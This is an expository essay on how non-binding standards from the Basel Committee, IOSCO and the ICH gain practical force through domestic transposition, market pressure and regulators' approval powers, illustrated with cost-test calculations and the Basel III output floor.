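# How soft standards from regulatory networks become effectively binding

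## Three regulatory networks and what it means for their standards to bind

A soft standard is a written norm that its issuer and its addressees agree is not legally binding. Much of the detailed regulation of international banking, securities markets and drug development starts out in this form. Officials from national regulators meet in a standing body, agree on a text without a treaty, and apply it at home. Scholars call such a body a regulatory network. No court enforces what a network agrees, yet compliance is common. The usual example is the 1988 accord on bank capital known as Basel I. Its drafters meant it for the internationally active banks of Luxembourg and the G10 group of rich economies, but over 100 other countries adopted it, as Barr and Miller (2006) recount in *Global Administrative Law*. Financial law has long faced the question of why regulators and firms follow a text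 that nobody obliges them to follow. The same question has arisen more recently in the testing of AI models, where developers and governments also rely largely on voluntary norms.

### The Basel Committee, IOSCO and the ICH

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets capital and liquidity standards for banks. The central bank governors of the G10 created it in 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt, and it now has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance* (2023). Its members are technical authorities, and political institutions such as the European Commission attend as observers. In Basel I, the Committee set a minimum ratio of a bank's capital to its risk-weighted assets, which are the sum of its assets after each is multiplied by a weight for its riskiness.

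Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, members decide by consensus and send major decisions for endorsement to an oversight group of central bank governors and heads of supervision. Under Section 3, the Committee has no formal supranational authority and its decisions "do not have legal force." In Section 5, however, members commit to implement the standards at home within a timeframe that the Committee sets, and to undergo reviews of their rules and supervision. This commitment doesn't cover the Committee's guidelines, which elaborate the standards, or its sound practices, which mostly describe what supervisors and banks already do.

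IOSCO, the International Organization of Securities Commissions, is far larger. Its annual meeting brings together over 200 members from over 130 jurisdictions, according to the financial news service Mondo Visione. Under its by-laws, national securities commissions are ordinary members with one vote each. Other public bodies can join as associates, and stock exchanges and self-regulatory organisations as affiliates. Neither group can vote, though at the general assembly associates may speak and affiliates may listen. A resolution put to a vote needs a majority of the members attending, or two thirds if it changes the by-laws. Besides its principles for securities regulation, IOSCO maintains a Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding, under which commissions help one another obtain information for enforcement cases. A commission must sign the memorandum before it can become an ordinary member.

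IOSCO was late to deny explicitly that its standards have legal force. IOSCO (2015) added By-law 83 by a resolution of its Presidents Committee, under which its standards and other documents "are not binding and do not give rise to any legal rights or obligations". The by-law goes further than the Basel text because it also bars anyone from treating a member's participation in a project as a judgement on that member's future rules. IOSCO can suspend or expel members only for repeatedly failing to pay their contributions.

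The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes technical guidelines for medicines and includes the drug industry alongside regulators. It began in 1990 as a conference of regulatory authorities and trade associations from the European Union, the United States and Japan. According to *Transnational pharmacogovernance*, regulators and industry decided on standards together for 25 years, and the industry's international federation housed the secretariat and at first paid for it. Criticism of industry's role led to reforms in 2012 and 2015, and the conference became an association under Swiss law. By June 2026 it had 25 members and 43 observers, according to *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026), a notice by Swissmedic, the Swiss medicines regulator. The ICH's E6 guideline on good clinical practice, last revised in full in January 2025, sets out how companies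 should design, run and record trials on human subjects.

Lindström-Gommers (2016), then chair of the ICH Assembly, explained in *ICH Reform* that its members seek consensus on a guideline, and if they fail, only the regulators vote. She described the main duty of regulatory members as an "expectation to implement", a weaker term than "obligation". Dagron (2019), in *Global harmonization through public-private partnership*, classes the guidelines as non-binding but says they have become global standards that national regulators find very hard to ignore.

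A bank supervisor that ignores a Basel standard breaks a commitment to its peers, whereas a securities commission that ignores an IOSCO principle breaks no commitment, on the wording of By-law 83. Zaring (2015), in *Legal Obligation in International Law and International Finance*, calls financial regulators' disavowals of binding law disingenuous because he thinks their rules work much as traditional international law does. Milano and Zugliani (2019) disagree in *Capturing Commitment in Informal, Soft Law Instruments*, arguing that the Basel Committee's output is neither a legal act nor a legal fact under international law, and that it has succeeded because states translated it into domestic legislation. Milano and Zugliani seem right on the narrow legal point, since the members have put in writing that they create no law, but Zaring's argument is stronger as a description of how the members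 behave.

The decision rule also affects behaviour. Consensus gives every Basel member a veto, so a standard tends to settle at a level that all of them can tolerate. This makes it easier to follow but may also make it too weak to work. The 2023 chapter on the Committee lists poor compromises between national interests among the reasons Basel standards failed before the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

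### From network to regulator to firm

A soft standard usually reaches a bank or a drug company in two steps. The network addresses the standard to national regulators, and each regulator then imposes it on its firms. Regulators do this either by transposing the standard, which means rewriting it as domestic law, regulation or official guidance, or by applying it when they decide on a licence or a product. A standard can bind regulators without binding firms, or the reverse, so calling it "binding" is unclear unless one says whom it binds.

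The Egyptian Drug Authority's *Notice to Applicant* (2026) adopts the whole series of ICH quality guidelines, Q1 through Q14, as "binding technical references" for the development, manufacture and control of medicines. No treaty required the Authority to adopt the guidelines, but a company that wants to sell its product in Egypt must follow them.

International pressure led Japan to adopt Basel I but did not make its banks hold the required capital. Japan and Germany resisted the accord, which was costly for their banks, but gave in after the United States and the United Kingdom implied that they might exclude foreign banks without equivalent capital requirements. When Japan's economy later turned down, compliance became prohibitively expensive for Japanese banks, and the authorities under-enforced the accord, as Lyngen (2012) relates in *Basel III*.

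A standard can also reach a firm without going through the firm's home regulator. The regulator of a country where a foreign firm wants to operate, called the host regulator, can require compliance as a condition of entry, whatever the rules are at home.

### A cost test for "effectively binding"

If legal form does not settle whether a standard binds, something else has to. The test here is one of cost. A soft standard is effectively binding on a given addressee when that addressee expects to lose more by departing from it than by following it. Let C be the cost of compliance. Suppose that there are n routes by which a departure can bring a penalty, that route i does so with probability pᵢ, and that the loss which follows is Lᵢ. The addressee complies when

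C < p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

An imaginary bank's home country has not transposed a capital standard, so domestic law adds nothing to the right-hand side. Holding the extra capital would cost the bank $60 million a year. If it does not hold the capital, it faces the following risks.

| Route | Probability | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A host regulator restricts its foreign branch | 0.2 | $150m | $30m |
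| Lenders and investors charge it more | 0.5 | $50m | $25m |
| A critical outside assessment prompts its home supervisor to curb its business | 0.1 | $200m | $20m |

The expected losses add up to $75 million, so the bank complies. No single route comes close to $60 million, and the two largest together reach only $55 million. An observer who studied the routes one at a time would correctly find each too weak to explain the bank's conduct, but would be wrong to infer that the standard has no force.

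The result is also fragile. If the chance of action by the host regulator fell from 0.2 to 0.05, the total would drop to $52.5 million and the bank would stop complying. C might also rise to $80 million in a recession, when new capital is expensive, and the standard would stop binding even though no regulator or investor had changed course. Something like this appears to have happened in Japan.

The figures are invented, and nobody measures the real quantities well. The losses may also overlap. If lenders charge more because the host regulator has acted, adding both losses in full exaggerates the penalty. Each probability includes the chance that anyone notices the departure, so a departure that outsiders cannot see carries a small expected penalty. If the addressee is a regulator, C is largely political and includes lobbying by domestic banks and the fear of putting them at a disadvantage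 against foreign rivals. A regulator's losses may consist of standing among its peers, which has no obvious monetary value.

### Adoption, application and cause

The inequality predicts whether an addressee will comply, but it does not show that the standard caused the compliance. If a bank would have held the same capital for its own reasons, C is zero, and any penalty, however small, satisfies the inequality. Discussions of soft law often conflate four things that need to be separated: adoption on paper, application in practice, conformity that would have happened anyway, and conformity that the standard caused.

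The figure of over 100 countries for Basel I measures adoption on paper, and Barr and Miller themselves note that implementation varied widely. Lyngen reports that many supervisors, under pressure from banks, allowed top-quality capital to include instruments that seemed unlikely to absorb losses, so banks could in effect overstate their capital while the rule remained in force. Official tallies may not reveal these failures. Walter (2004), in *When do governments implement voluntary codes and standards?*, a paper on financial codes in East Asia, doubts that the international institutions involved have a strong interest in exposing how far compliance has failed.

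For medicines, a survey covers both the adoption and the application of ICH guidelines. *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation* (Eglovitch, 2024) reports that the survey found adoption had risen since 2019 among observers and non-founding members, and that companies and regulators were in "good alignment" on adherence. The ICH commissioned the survey, which is a reason for some caution.

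Cause is harder to establish, and it can differ between countries that adopt the same text at the same time. In the 1980s American banks held large amounts of doubtful foreign debt. According to the political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors, whose account Lyngen summarises, American voters opposed a bail-out and the government turned to higher capital requirements instead. But it feared that acting alone would put its banks at a disadvantage. In late 1986 the United States and the United Kingdom held back work on their own capital standards to develop a common one. American banks would therefore probably have faced stricter rules without Basel I, although the accord reduced the competitive disadvantage of imposing them. Japan adopted the accord after a threat of exclusion, and its authorities seem very unlikely to have chosen the same rule unprompted.

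Quillin (2004), in *The effects of international soft law on state behaviour*, examined whether the Basel accord itself had brought the credit-risk rules of 18 developed states closer together between 1988 and 2000. China's adoption of Basel III, the package that followed the 2007–2008 crisis, is a mixed case. Xi (2016), in *Why Has Basel III Become Hard Law for China?*, attributes it partly to the institutional interests of the Chinese banking regulator. The international text may well have mattered there, but as a tool the regulator used for its own purposes.

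### Brummer, Ho and Verdier on why countries comply

Theories of compliance with soft financial law differ mainly in which part of the inequality they stress. Brummer (2010), in *How International Financial Law Works (and How it Doesn't)*, starts by observing that financial rules often favour some countries over others. Sanctions would be unnecessary if the rules only solved a coordination problem, such as which side of the road to drive on, because every country would gain by complying. But some countries lose, and Brummer argues that reputational damage and market sanctions, which belong on the right-hand side of the inequality, hold them to the rules. His theory works less well for countries with little to lose. A small, capital-poor state may attract more money with lax rules than it loses through its poor reputation.

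*Compliance and International Soft Law* (Ho 2002) tested such ideas on data from 107 countries and their implementation of Basel I. Market forces explained part of the pattern, but domestic institutions also mattered. One of the most robust results was that democracies were more likely to implement the accord. Ho also found some evidence that divided government and corruption were associated with lower compliance. Countries that had been through a banking crisis were less likely to comply, which is evidence against the idea that governments adopt such standards because they have learned from failure. These findings concern states, the first link in the chain, and don't show how the banks in those states behaved.

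Pierre-Hugues Verdier is more sceptical of the networks themselves. In a 2009 article that Lyngen summarises, he argues that these groups of experts are closer to politics than their admirers suggest. Politicians appoint the regulators, write their statutes and can threaten to intervene, so domestic industry can put pressure on regulators indirectly, through politicians. When a standard helps some countries at the expense of others, a settlement may also require concessions in unrelated fields or outright threats, and regulatory agencies are badly placed to use either. Verdier (2013) extends this reasoning to the survival of soft law, arguing that the large developed jurisdictions, their financial industries and their regulators gain from standards they can adjust at home when interests conflict.

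The accounts are compatible until C rises for a powerful country. Brummer's mechanism should then keep the country in line if the reputational and market penalties for departing from the standard are severe enough, whereas Verdier would expect domestic interests to prevail. The later history of Basel I favours Verdier. Japan under-enforced the accord when it began to hurt, and the United States and the United Kingdom lost interest in uniform capital standards once their own banks had recapitalised. Barr and Miller think that many countries outside the Committee, by contrast, had little choice but to adopt Basel standards, because access to the major financial markets required them and the IMF and the World Bank increasingly looked for them. How much of this pressure came from investors is disputed. Chey (2007), in *Do markets enhance convergence on international standards?*, uses South Korea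 and Taiwan to challenge the view that market forces drove convergence on the accord.

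## Rewriting bank and securities standards as domestic law

Transposition, or rewriting a soft standard as domestic law, is the most direct way to make the standard bind a firm. Once a legislature or an agency has done this, a bank that departs from the standard breaks the law of its own country. Under the cost test, the penalty becomes both much more likely and much larger. Members of the Basel Committee have committed to transposing its standards, but the text can change in each jurisdiction's rule-making process, where most participants took no part in the Basel negotiations.

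### The European Union's procedure

The Basel Committee agreed the final part of Basel III in December 2017. The European Union made it binding on European banks through *Regulation (EU) 2024/1623*. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so national parliaments do not have to pass it separately.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the text in 2021. The European Central Bank gave an opinion, and national parliaments received the draft. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of member states' ministers, then had the power to rewrite it. The Council settled its position in November 2022 and the Parliament in February 2023, according to the documentation site europeansources.info. Their negotiators reached an informal deal that June, and both bodies formally approved it in the spring of 2024, more than six years after the agreement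 in Basel.

The negotiators worked from a table of more than 1,100 lines, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which sets the Commission's, the Council's and the Parliament's versions of each clause side by side. Some details stayed open even after adoption, because the law leaves them to technical standards that the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, drafts and the Commission adopts.

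In the resulting compromise, set out in the preamble, the European Union commits to implementing the Basel reform "faithfully" while avoiding a significant rise in overall capital requirements and allowing for the particular features of its economy. Departures from the international text should be temporary where possible.

### The American procedure

Basel standards become American rules without a vote in Congress. Three agencies write the rules together: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. They publish a notice of proposed rulemaking, invite written public comments, revise the text and adopt a final rule. The Administrative Procedure Act requires them to consider the comments, and a court can strike down a rule that it finds arbitrary. Congress can overturn a final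 rule by a joint resolution, which the president may veto. It can also limit the agencies' choices in advance, as it did in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which set minimum levels for banks' capital requirements that the agencies then had to build into their version of Basel III.

Comments can change a rule, especially when legislators support them. *The Politics of State Compliance with International 'Soft Law' in Finance* (Quaglia, 2019) describes how the Basel III rules that the agencies proposed in 2012 drew more than 2,000 comments. Community banks, which are small local lenders, asked for an exemption in a petition with over 14,000 signatures, and more than fifty senators from both parties wrote to warn of unintended consequences. The final rule of 2013 kept community banks within Basel III but eased their treatment in three areas, including home mortgages.

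Europe is further along than the United States in writing the final part of Basel III into law. The American agencies issued their current proposal on 19 March 2026, in the OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026), and took comments until 18 June. On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress she expected a final vote by the end of the year, as Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman*.

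### What a bank faces if it falls short

Basel standards carry penalties only once a jurisdiction writes them into its banking law. In the euro area, the European Central Bank directly supervises the largest banks. It can require a bank to hold more capital, restrict its dividends and business, and withdraw its licence. It can also fine a bank up to 10% of its annual turnover, or up to twice what the bank gained from the breach.

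The American sanctions are more automatic. Under a statutory regime called prompt corrective action, an insured bank whose total capital falls below 8% of its risk-weighted assets counts as undercapitalised. It must file a plan to restore its capital, and the law limits its growth and dividends. If its tangible equity falls to 2% of total assets, regulators must normally take it over or close it within 90 days.

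These sanctions predate the final Basel III rules and apply to them without new bargaining over enforcement. Banks also report their capital to their supervisors regularly, so an open shortfall is hard to hide. Transposition therefore makes a breach of a Basel standard likely to be detected and subject to a large penalty, provided that the supervisor is willing to act. Japan's authorities were unwilling to do so when Basel I became expensive, and they under-enforced it.

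### One Basel rule on a bank's balance sheet

The output floor is a good rule to follow through this process because it comes down to a single number. A bank can calculate its risk-weighted assets in two ways. Under the standardised approach it applies fixed weights from the rulebook. With its supervisor's approval it can instead estimate most of the inputs with its own internal models, which on average produce lower requirements. After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee concluded that such models tend to underestimate risk, and in 2017 it limited how far they could reduce a bank's capital. Let M be the modelled figure and S the standardised one. The risk-weighted assets that count are then

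max(M, 0.725 × S)

Take a bank with a standardised figure of €80 billion and a modelled figure of €45 billion. The floor is 72.5% of €80 billion, or €58 billion. Because that exceeds €45 billion, the bank must use it. At the minimum ratio of 8%, required capital rises from €3.6 billion to €4.64 billion, an increase of €1.04 billion or 29%. (Real requirements are higher, since supervisors add buffers to the 8%.)

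The European Union copied the 72.5% floor exactly but phased it in. The floor would not affect the bank in the example until 2027, when it first rises above 56.25%, the ratio of the bank's modelled figure to its standardised one.

| Year | Floor, % of S | Floor | Risk-weighted assets used | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50% | €40bn | €45bn | €3.60bn |
| 2026 | 55% | €44bn | €45bn | €3.60bn |
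| 2027 | 60% | €48bn | €48bn | €3.84bn |
| 2028 | 65% | €52bn | €52bn | €4.16bn |
| 2029 | 70% | €56bn | €56bn | €4.48bn |
| 2030 | 72.5% | €58bn | €58bn | €4.64bn |

If the bank has only €3.6 billion of capital, it can raise more by keeping profits instead of paying dividends, or by selling new shares. It can also shrink, but to meet the full floor with €3.6 billion, it would have to cut its standardised figure by 22%, to about €62 billion.

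The floor also changes which loans are worth making. Suppose the bank's model gives a mortgage a weight of 15% and the rulebook gives it 35%. Before the floor binds, €100 million of such mortgages requires €1.2 million of capital. Afterwards it requires about €2 million, because the requirement is then based on 72.5% of the rulebook weight. The floor therefore raises capital requirements most for loans that models treat as far safer than the rulebook does.

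European legislators softened the rule at this point by reducing some of the weights that go into S, while keeping the 72.5%. Most European companies have no credit rating, and a loan to an unrated company normally carries a weight of 100%. Until the end of 2032, a bank may use 65% when it calculates the floor, if its own model estimates the company's yearly chance of default at no more than 0.5%. If the example bank had €10 billion of such loans, its standardised figure would fall by €3.5 billion and its required capital under the full floor by about €200 million. Member states may allow a similar concession for low-risk mortgages, on conditions that include a record of very low losses. The law caps any extension of these concessions at four years.

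The American agencies' 2026 proposal would replace the present two capital calculations with a single one for banks with at least $700 billion in assets, as the law firm Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026) explains. It would abolish internal models for credit risk and operational risk, leaving no modelled figure in those areas for an output floor to limit. Banks could still use models for market risk, the risk of losses on traded assets, but the agencies rejected the output floor there, according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*. The proposal is thus stricter than Basel on internal models and looser on the output floor. The agencies expect capital requirements for large banks to fall modestly overall, according to the OCC (2026).

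### IOSCO's rating code and benchmark principles

Securities standards have taken less regular routes into law. Two of IOSCO's texts became part of EU law in quite different ways.

The first was a code of conduct for credit rating agencies, the firms that grade how likely borrowers are to repay. IOSCO published it in 2004 and asked the agencies directly to adopt their own codes and explain where and why these differed from IOSCO's. The large agencies published such codes. In 2006 the European Commission decided that the codes were enough for the time being and asked Europe's committee of securities regulators to monitor compliance.

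During the crisis of 2007–09, securities built from American mortgages lost much of their value despite top ratings. The EU responded with Regulation 1060/2009, which requires rating agencies established in the EU to register (Article 14). Banks and insurers may use a rating for regulatory purposes only if it comes from a registered agency or through one of the channels for foreign ratings (Article 4). An agency outside the system would therefore lose much of its European market. Since 2011 the European Securities and Markets Authority has supervised the agencies, and it can fine them up to 20% of their annual turnover.

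The EU regulation kept some of the code's substance. When IOSCO revised the code in 2008, it told agencies to stop their analysts from advising on the design of the structured products that they rate, and the regulation contains the same ban. The voluntary code supplied wording and a list of known conflicts of interest, but legislators acted because the ratings had failed. The code may even have delayed the law, since in 2006 it gave the Commission a reason not to propose one.

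The second text, IOSCO's 19 principles for administrators of financial benchmarks, entered EU law without being rewritten. IOSCO issued them in 2013, after banks had manipulated LIBOR, an interest rate used in contracts worldwide. The EU Benchmarks Regulation of 2016 restricts banks, funds and other supervised firms in the EU to benchmarks that meet its conditions. An administrator outside the EU, such as one in New York or Tokyo, can qualify in several ways, including individual recognition under Article 32. The applicant must comply with most of the regulation, but may do so by applying the IOSCO principles if the authority accepts that this is equivalent. An external auditor's assessment can serve as evidence.

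IOSCO's wording thus gained legal effect for firms whose home countries may have no benchmark law. The sanction for failing to qualify is loss of access, since supervised European firms may not use the benchmark. This is still weaker than full transposition, because the principles are one way to meet the EU's requirements and a European authority decides whether the applicant's use of them is sufficient.

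### Why the same countries comply unevenly

The United States pressed for Basel II in 2004 but did not apply it before the financial crisis. The EU helped to write Basel III in 2010, but the Basel Committee later judged the EU's version materially non-compliant. Both cases count against the view that powerful jurisdictions comply easily because they write standards to suit themselves. The number of bodies able to block a rule does not explain the pattern either, because it is high in both jurisdictions and hardly changed between the two accords.

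Quaglia's explanation is based on who takes part at each stage. She compared the two accords in the two jurisdictions, tracing each decision through official documents, lobbying papers and two rounds of interviews with policymakers and bankers. Her starting hypotheses were that elected politicians would leave the Basel talks to regulators, and that large international banks would have more influence there than domestic ones. At the domestic stage, she expected politicians to vet what the regulators had agreed, and domestic banks to join forces with politicians and ordinary companies to delay or alter it.

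Basel II in the United States is her clearest case. American regulators chose to apply it only to about a dozen large banks, which held about two thirds of the country's bank assets. An official study in 2005 estimated that these banks' required capital would fall by about 15% on average, and by more than 26% at half of them. The roughly 7,000 other banks, which would stay on Basel I and compete against rivals that needed less capital, complained to Congress. Small banks have an advantage there because most districts contain some, while the big banks are concentrated in a few states. The agencies adopted a final rule only in December 2007, after the Basel deadline, and it limited how far capital could fall.

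In the EU, the same accord produced no comparable losers. It applied to all banks, and a study for the Commission estimated its effect on capital at between a 3% fall and a 2% rise. Legislators adopted it in 2006. Basel III reversed the positions, because many continental banks, especially savings and cooperative banks, relied on instruments that mix debt and equity, and the new accord largely excluded these from top-quality capital. The banks had failed to change this in Basel, but at home they allied with business associations, which warned that small companies would lose credit, and they won much of what they wanted. The EU law accepted some mixed instruments, let banking groups count insurance capital twice and lowered the risk weight on loans to small firms. A British Treasury minister complained in 2012, "We are not implementing the Basel agreement."

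This makes Verdier's claim that domestic industry reaches regulators through politicians more precise. The industry is divided, and banks that don't get their way in Basel may still get it at home. But the evidence comes from only four cases, and they concern adoption on paper. In the American case, the FDIC and several members of Congress also opposed Basel II, because they feared it would leave large banks with too little capital. A comparison of outcomes can't separate the effect of that fear from the effect of the small banks' grievance. The American departures from Basel II also kept capital higher, whereas the European departures from Basel III mostly weakened the standard. Both count as non-compliance under Quaglia's definition, but a supervisor worried about bank failures would hardly regard them as equivalent.

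Her first hypothesis also needs qualifying, because politicians did sometimes intervene early. Gerhard Schröder, then German chancellor, announced during the Basel II talks that he would not support an accord that hurt small and medium-sized companies, as Rogge (2020) recounts in *Transnational Financial Rulemaking*. The German parliament also took a position on Basel III in May 2010, months before the agreement.

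Domestic banks do not always have this power. *Compliance forces, domestic policy process, and international regulatory standards* (2019), a study of Turkey based on interviews with senior regulators and bankers, found that the regulator, unlike the banks, had direct access to the international talks. The regulator also had more resources and knew the negotiations better, and it used these advantages to overcome the banks' scepticism and push compliance through. Turkey is a single case, but it suggests that local opposition matters less where the regulator can set the terms and banks have few other ways to take part in the process.

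### Do regulators bind legislatures by agreeing abroad first?

Politicians have long complained that the decision comes too early, and Quaglia records three episodes. In 2003 the European Parliament endorsed the proposed Basel II rules but regretted that they had arisen without a democratic mandate. That year a committee of the US House of Representatives told regulators that Congress should review the accord before any final agreement. In 2005 members of both parties introduced a bill to create a common American position for Basel negotiations, but it failed.

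Carney and Benton (2023), writing for the American Bankers Association, the industry's lobby, object in *Basel reforms reveal shortcomings of international standard-setting process* that Basel standards end in rules with the force of law without the legislative review that a treaty or trade agreement goes through. The public can comment on the domestic proposal, but by then, they argue, regulators have committed themselves to their foreign counterparts, so the comment process is "little more than a formality." They propose that American regulators seek public comment before international talks begin.

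The reply is that domestic adoption is not a formality, because a Basel agreement leaves every domestic power intact. Legislators and agencies can amend, delay or refuse the standard, and they have done all three. Carney and Benton were writing in July 2023, just before the American agencies proposed their first version of the final Basel III rules. In March 2026, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), the agencies rescinded that proposal and issued a different one.

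The objection still holds in a weaker form, because the Basel text becomes the starting point and those who want something else have to organise against it. The Commission, the Council and the Parliament all kept the output floor at 72.5%, and the main concessions were temporary relief. The European Union says it is implementing the reform partly to signal its commitment to its partners in the G20, the group of major economies. A legislature that feels such an obligation is less free in practice to depart from the Basel text, even though it keeps the legal power to do so.

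The complaint also has more force in the United States than in the EU. American agencies negotiate in Basel and write the domestic rule, so commenters must persuade officials who have already agreed to the standard. In the EU, the Parliament and the Council make the final decision, and neither is a member of the Basel Committee. They are therefore freer to depart from the standard, but this also means that other members can rely less on what European regulators promise in Basel. The earlier consultation that Carney and Benton want might ease this conflict by involving likely opponents before regulators agree on a standard. But it would also give each country's lobbies a chance to fix its negotiating position in advance, and the Committee, which decides by consensus, could then find it harder to agree.

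### The conditions for transposition to work

To turn a standard into domestic law, the regulators who agreed on it must either have the power to make domestic rules or influence those who do. American agencies have that power, although Congress can make it politically difficult for them to use it. European regulators depend on legislators they cannot bind. A regulator in a position like Turkey's may succeed because its banks have little access to the negotiations.

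The domestic costs must also be tolerable to groups that can block the rule. Phase-in periods and temporary concessions can win their consent, as they did for the output floor, but they weaken the standard while they last. A standard that gives one part of an industry an advantage over another is at particular risk of being blocked. Basel II met far more resistance in the United States, where it divided the banks, than in the EU, where it applied to all of them.

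A precise standard is easier to write into law, and departures from it are easier to spot. Anyone can check whether a regulation contains the figure of 72.5%, though finding the lower weights that reduce its effect takes more work. With broad principles, such as IOSCO's for benchmarks, someone has to decide what counts as equivalent, so what the standard requires in practice depends largely on that person's judgement.

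Finally, the standard needs a domestic regime that can detect and punish breaches. Banks already had licences, reporting duties and supervisors when Basel III arrived, so legislators only had to change the rules. The EU had no comparable system for rating agencies in 2004, and it created registration, supervision and penalties only after the voluntary code had been in place for five years and the ratings had failed.

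## How drug regulators' approval power gives ICH guidelines force

A drug company needs permission to test a new medicine on people, and again to sell it. The United States, the European Union and Japan all had such rules before the ICH began in 1990, so ICH guidelines did not need their own enforcement system. A guideline can govern what a company does while remaining officially optional, because the regulator that publishes it also decides on the company's product. A bank standard, by contrast, usually binds a bank only after it is rewritten as domestic law.

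The guideline on good clinical practice, E6, shows how this works. It sets out the duties of a trial's sponsor (the company or institution responsible for it), the investigators who run it, and the ethics committees that review it. The ICH issued the first version in 1996. In June 2026 it added a second annex to the January 2025 revision, E6(R3).

### From a topic proposal to Step 5

Any ICH member or observer can propose a topic once a year. The Management Committee, which runs the organisation's operations, recommends some proposals to the Assembly of all members, which decides each June. A small group then has about 60 days to write a concept paper on the problem. Once the paper is approved, the group has another 30 days to finish a business plan covering costs and benefits. An expert working group then starts drafting, and the text goes through five steps, which ICH's *30th Anniversary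 Publication* (2021) describes.

| Step | What happens | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experts settle a draft text | The working group's technical leads |
| 2a | Members confirm their consensus on the draft | Regulators and industry |
| 2b | The draft goes out for public consultation | Regulators |
| 3 | Regulators consult at home and the experts revise the text | The working group |
| 4 | The Assembly adopts the final guideline | Regulators |
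| 5 | Each regulator implements the guideline | Each regulator separately |

The consultation at Step 3 can be large. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) collected 203 pages of comments on the main text of E6(R3), published them in its *Overview of comments on ICH E6 (R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice*, and passed them to the working group.

Annex 2 applies good clinical practice to newer kinds of trial, such as those in which patients take part from home or receive the treatment as part of ordinary care. It also covers data from outside the trial, such as health records. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* that the final version differs little from the draft of November 2024. Among other additions, the final version allows investigators to obtain a patient's consent by video call and requires sponsors to make sure outside data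 are fit for their purpose. The annex has passed Step 4, and regulators are now implementing it.

At Step 5, each regulator issues the guideline as a different kind of document. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes it as guidance for industry. In the EU, the EMA's committee for human medicines turns it into a European scientific guideline, according to EMA's *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals*. Japan's health ministry issues a Japanese translation as an administrative notification. None of these documents is legislation. The dates also differ. The main text of E6(R3) took effect in the EU in July 2025, and the FDA published its version that September. The ICH wants regulators to avoid adding or dropping requirements, but accepts extra explanation where a guideline is too general to use.

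### Why companies follow guidance that binds nobody

Under 21 CFR 10.115, reproduced in FDA's *Good guidance practices* (2019), FDA guidance binds neither the public nor the agency, and a company may use another approach if it satisfies the underlying statutes and regulations. Guidance may not contain words such as "shall" or "must" unless they describe an existing legal requirement. Drafts from international negotiations, such as those at the ICH, may keep their mandatory wording, but the FDA has to remove it from the final version. A company that thinks an official has treated guidance as binding can complain to the official's supervisor, and eventually to an ombudsman.

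The same regulation makes departing from guidance harder than this suggests. FDA staff may do so only with "appropriate justification and supervisory concurrence," neither of which a reviewer needs to accept the usual method. The company must show that its alternative meets a broad statutory test of safety and effectiveness, and it usually learns whether it has succeeded only after paying for the trial.

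The fullest evidence on how companies respond comes from Parrillo (2019), in *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, who interviewed 135 people in American agencies, companies and advocacy groups across eight fields of regulation. He found that the pressure to follow guidance is strong where a firm needs an agency's approval in advance, and that it grows with four things:

- the value of the approval to the firm
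- the firm's uncertainty about what the agency will accept
- the cost of applying again after a refusal
- the agency's freedom to delay

Drug approval scores high on all four. A former senior FDA official told Parrillo that the way to get a drug approved is to find out what the agency wants, then "do it and don't argue." Companies can ask in advance whether an alternative would be acceptable, but according to another former official, the agency often replies that they may try it and "it will be a review issue," meaning that the FDA will decide only after the company has spent the money. A trade association official said that companies seeking approval almost always follow even draft guidance.

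Parrillo's comparisons within the Environmental Protection Agency are more persuasive than the FDA quotations, because they suggest that the pressure to follow guidance comes from the structure of approval. A carmaker cannot ship a new model until the agency certifies its emissions, and a delay of a year or two lets competitors get ahead, so carmakers do what the certifying office wants. A paper mill that applies on time to renew its emissions permit may keep operating under the old one while it waits, so it is freer to argue. Pesticide makers follow guidance closely until the agency registers their product, and much less afterwards, because cancelling a registration takes a long proceeding.

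Officials also have reasons to refuse exceptions. Competitors complain when one firm gets special treatment, each exception invites further requests, and assessing an unusual method takes staff time. Parrillo attributes most of the rigidity to these pressures and to the approval system that Congress created, and little of it to officials trying to make binding rules without formal rulemaking. His interviews can't measure how often companies depart from guidance, and his questions concerned American guidance in general, not just ICH guidelines. But industry lawyers, former officials and the FDA's critics at the advocacy group Public Citizen all described the same pressure, although they disagree about much else.

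### What a year's delay does to the calculation

The cost test shows why a small risk of delay can be enough to make a company follow a guideline. Suppose a company is planning the final trial of a new drug. Monitoring the trial and keeping records as the guideline recommends would cost $40 million, while the company's own method would cost $25 million. The cost of compliance, C, is the difference, $15 million.

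The company's method adds 20 percentage points to the chance that reviewers will doubt the data. If they do, the company must run another study for $40 million and wait an extra year for approval. The delay would lose the company a year of earnings from the drug, or $300 million, because the patent expires on the same date either way. The total loss would be $340 million, so the method adds 20% of that, or $68 million, to the company's expected loss, and the company follows the guideline instead.

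| Situation | Added chance of delay | Loss if delayed | Expected loss | Saving from departing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 20% | $340m | $68m | $15m | Follow |
| FDA staff signal that they will probably accept the method | 3% | $340m | $10.2m | $15m | Depart |
| The drug would earn only $30m a year | 20% | $70m | $14m | $15m | Depart, narrowly |

In the original case, the company should depart from the guideline only if the added chance of delay is below 4.4%, which is $15 million divided by $340 million. The imaginary bank complied because several weak penalties added up, but for this company the risk of delay is enough on its own.

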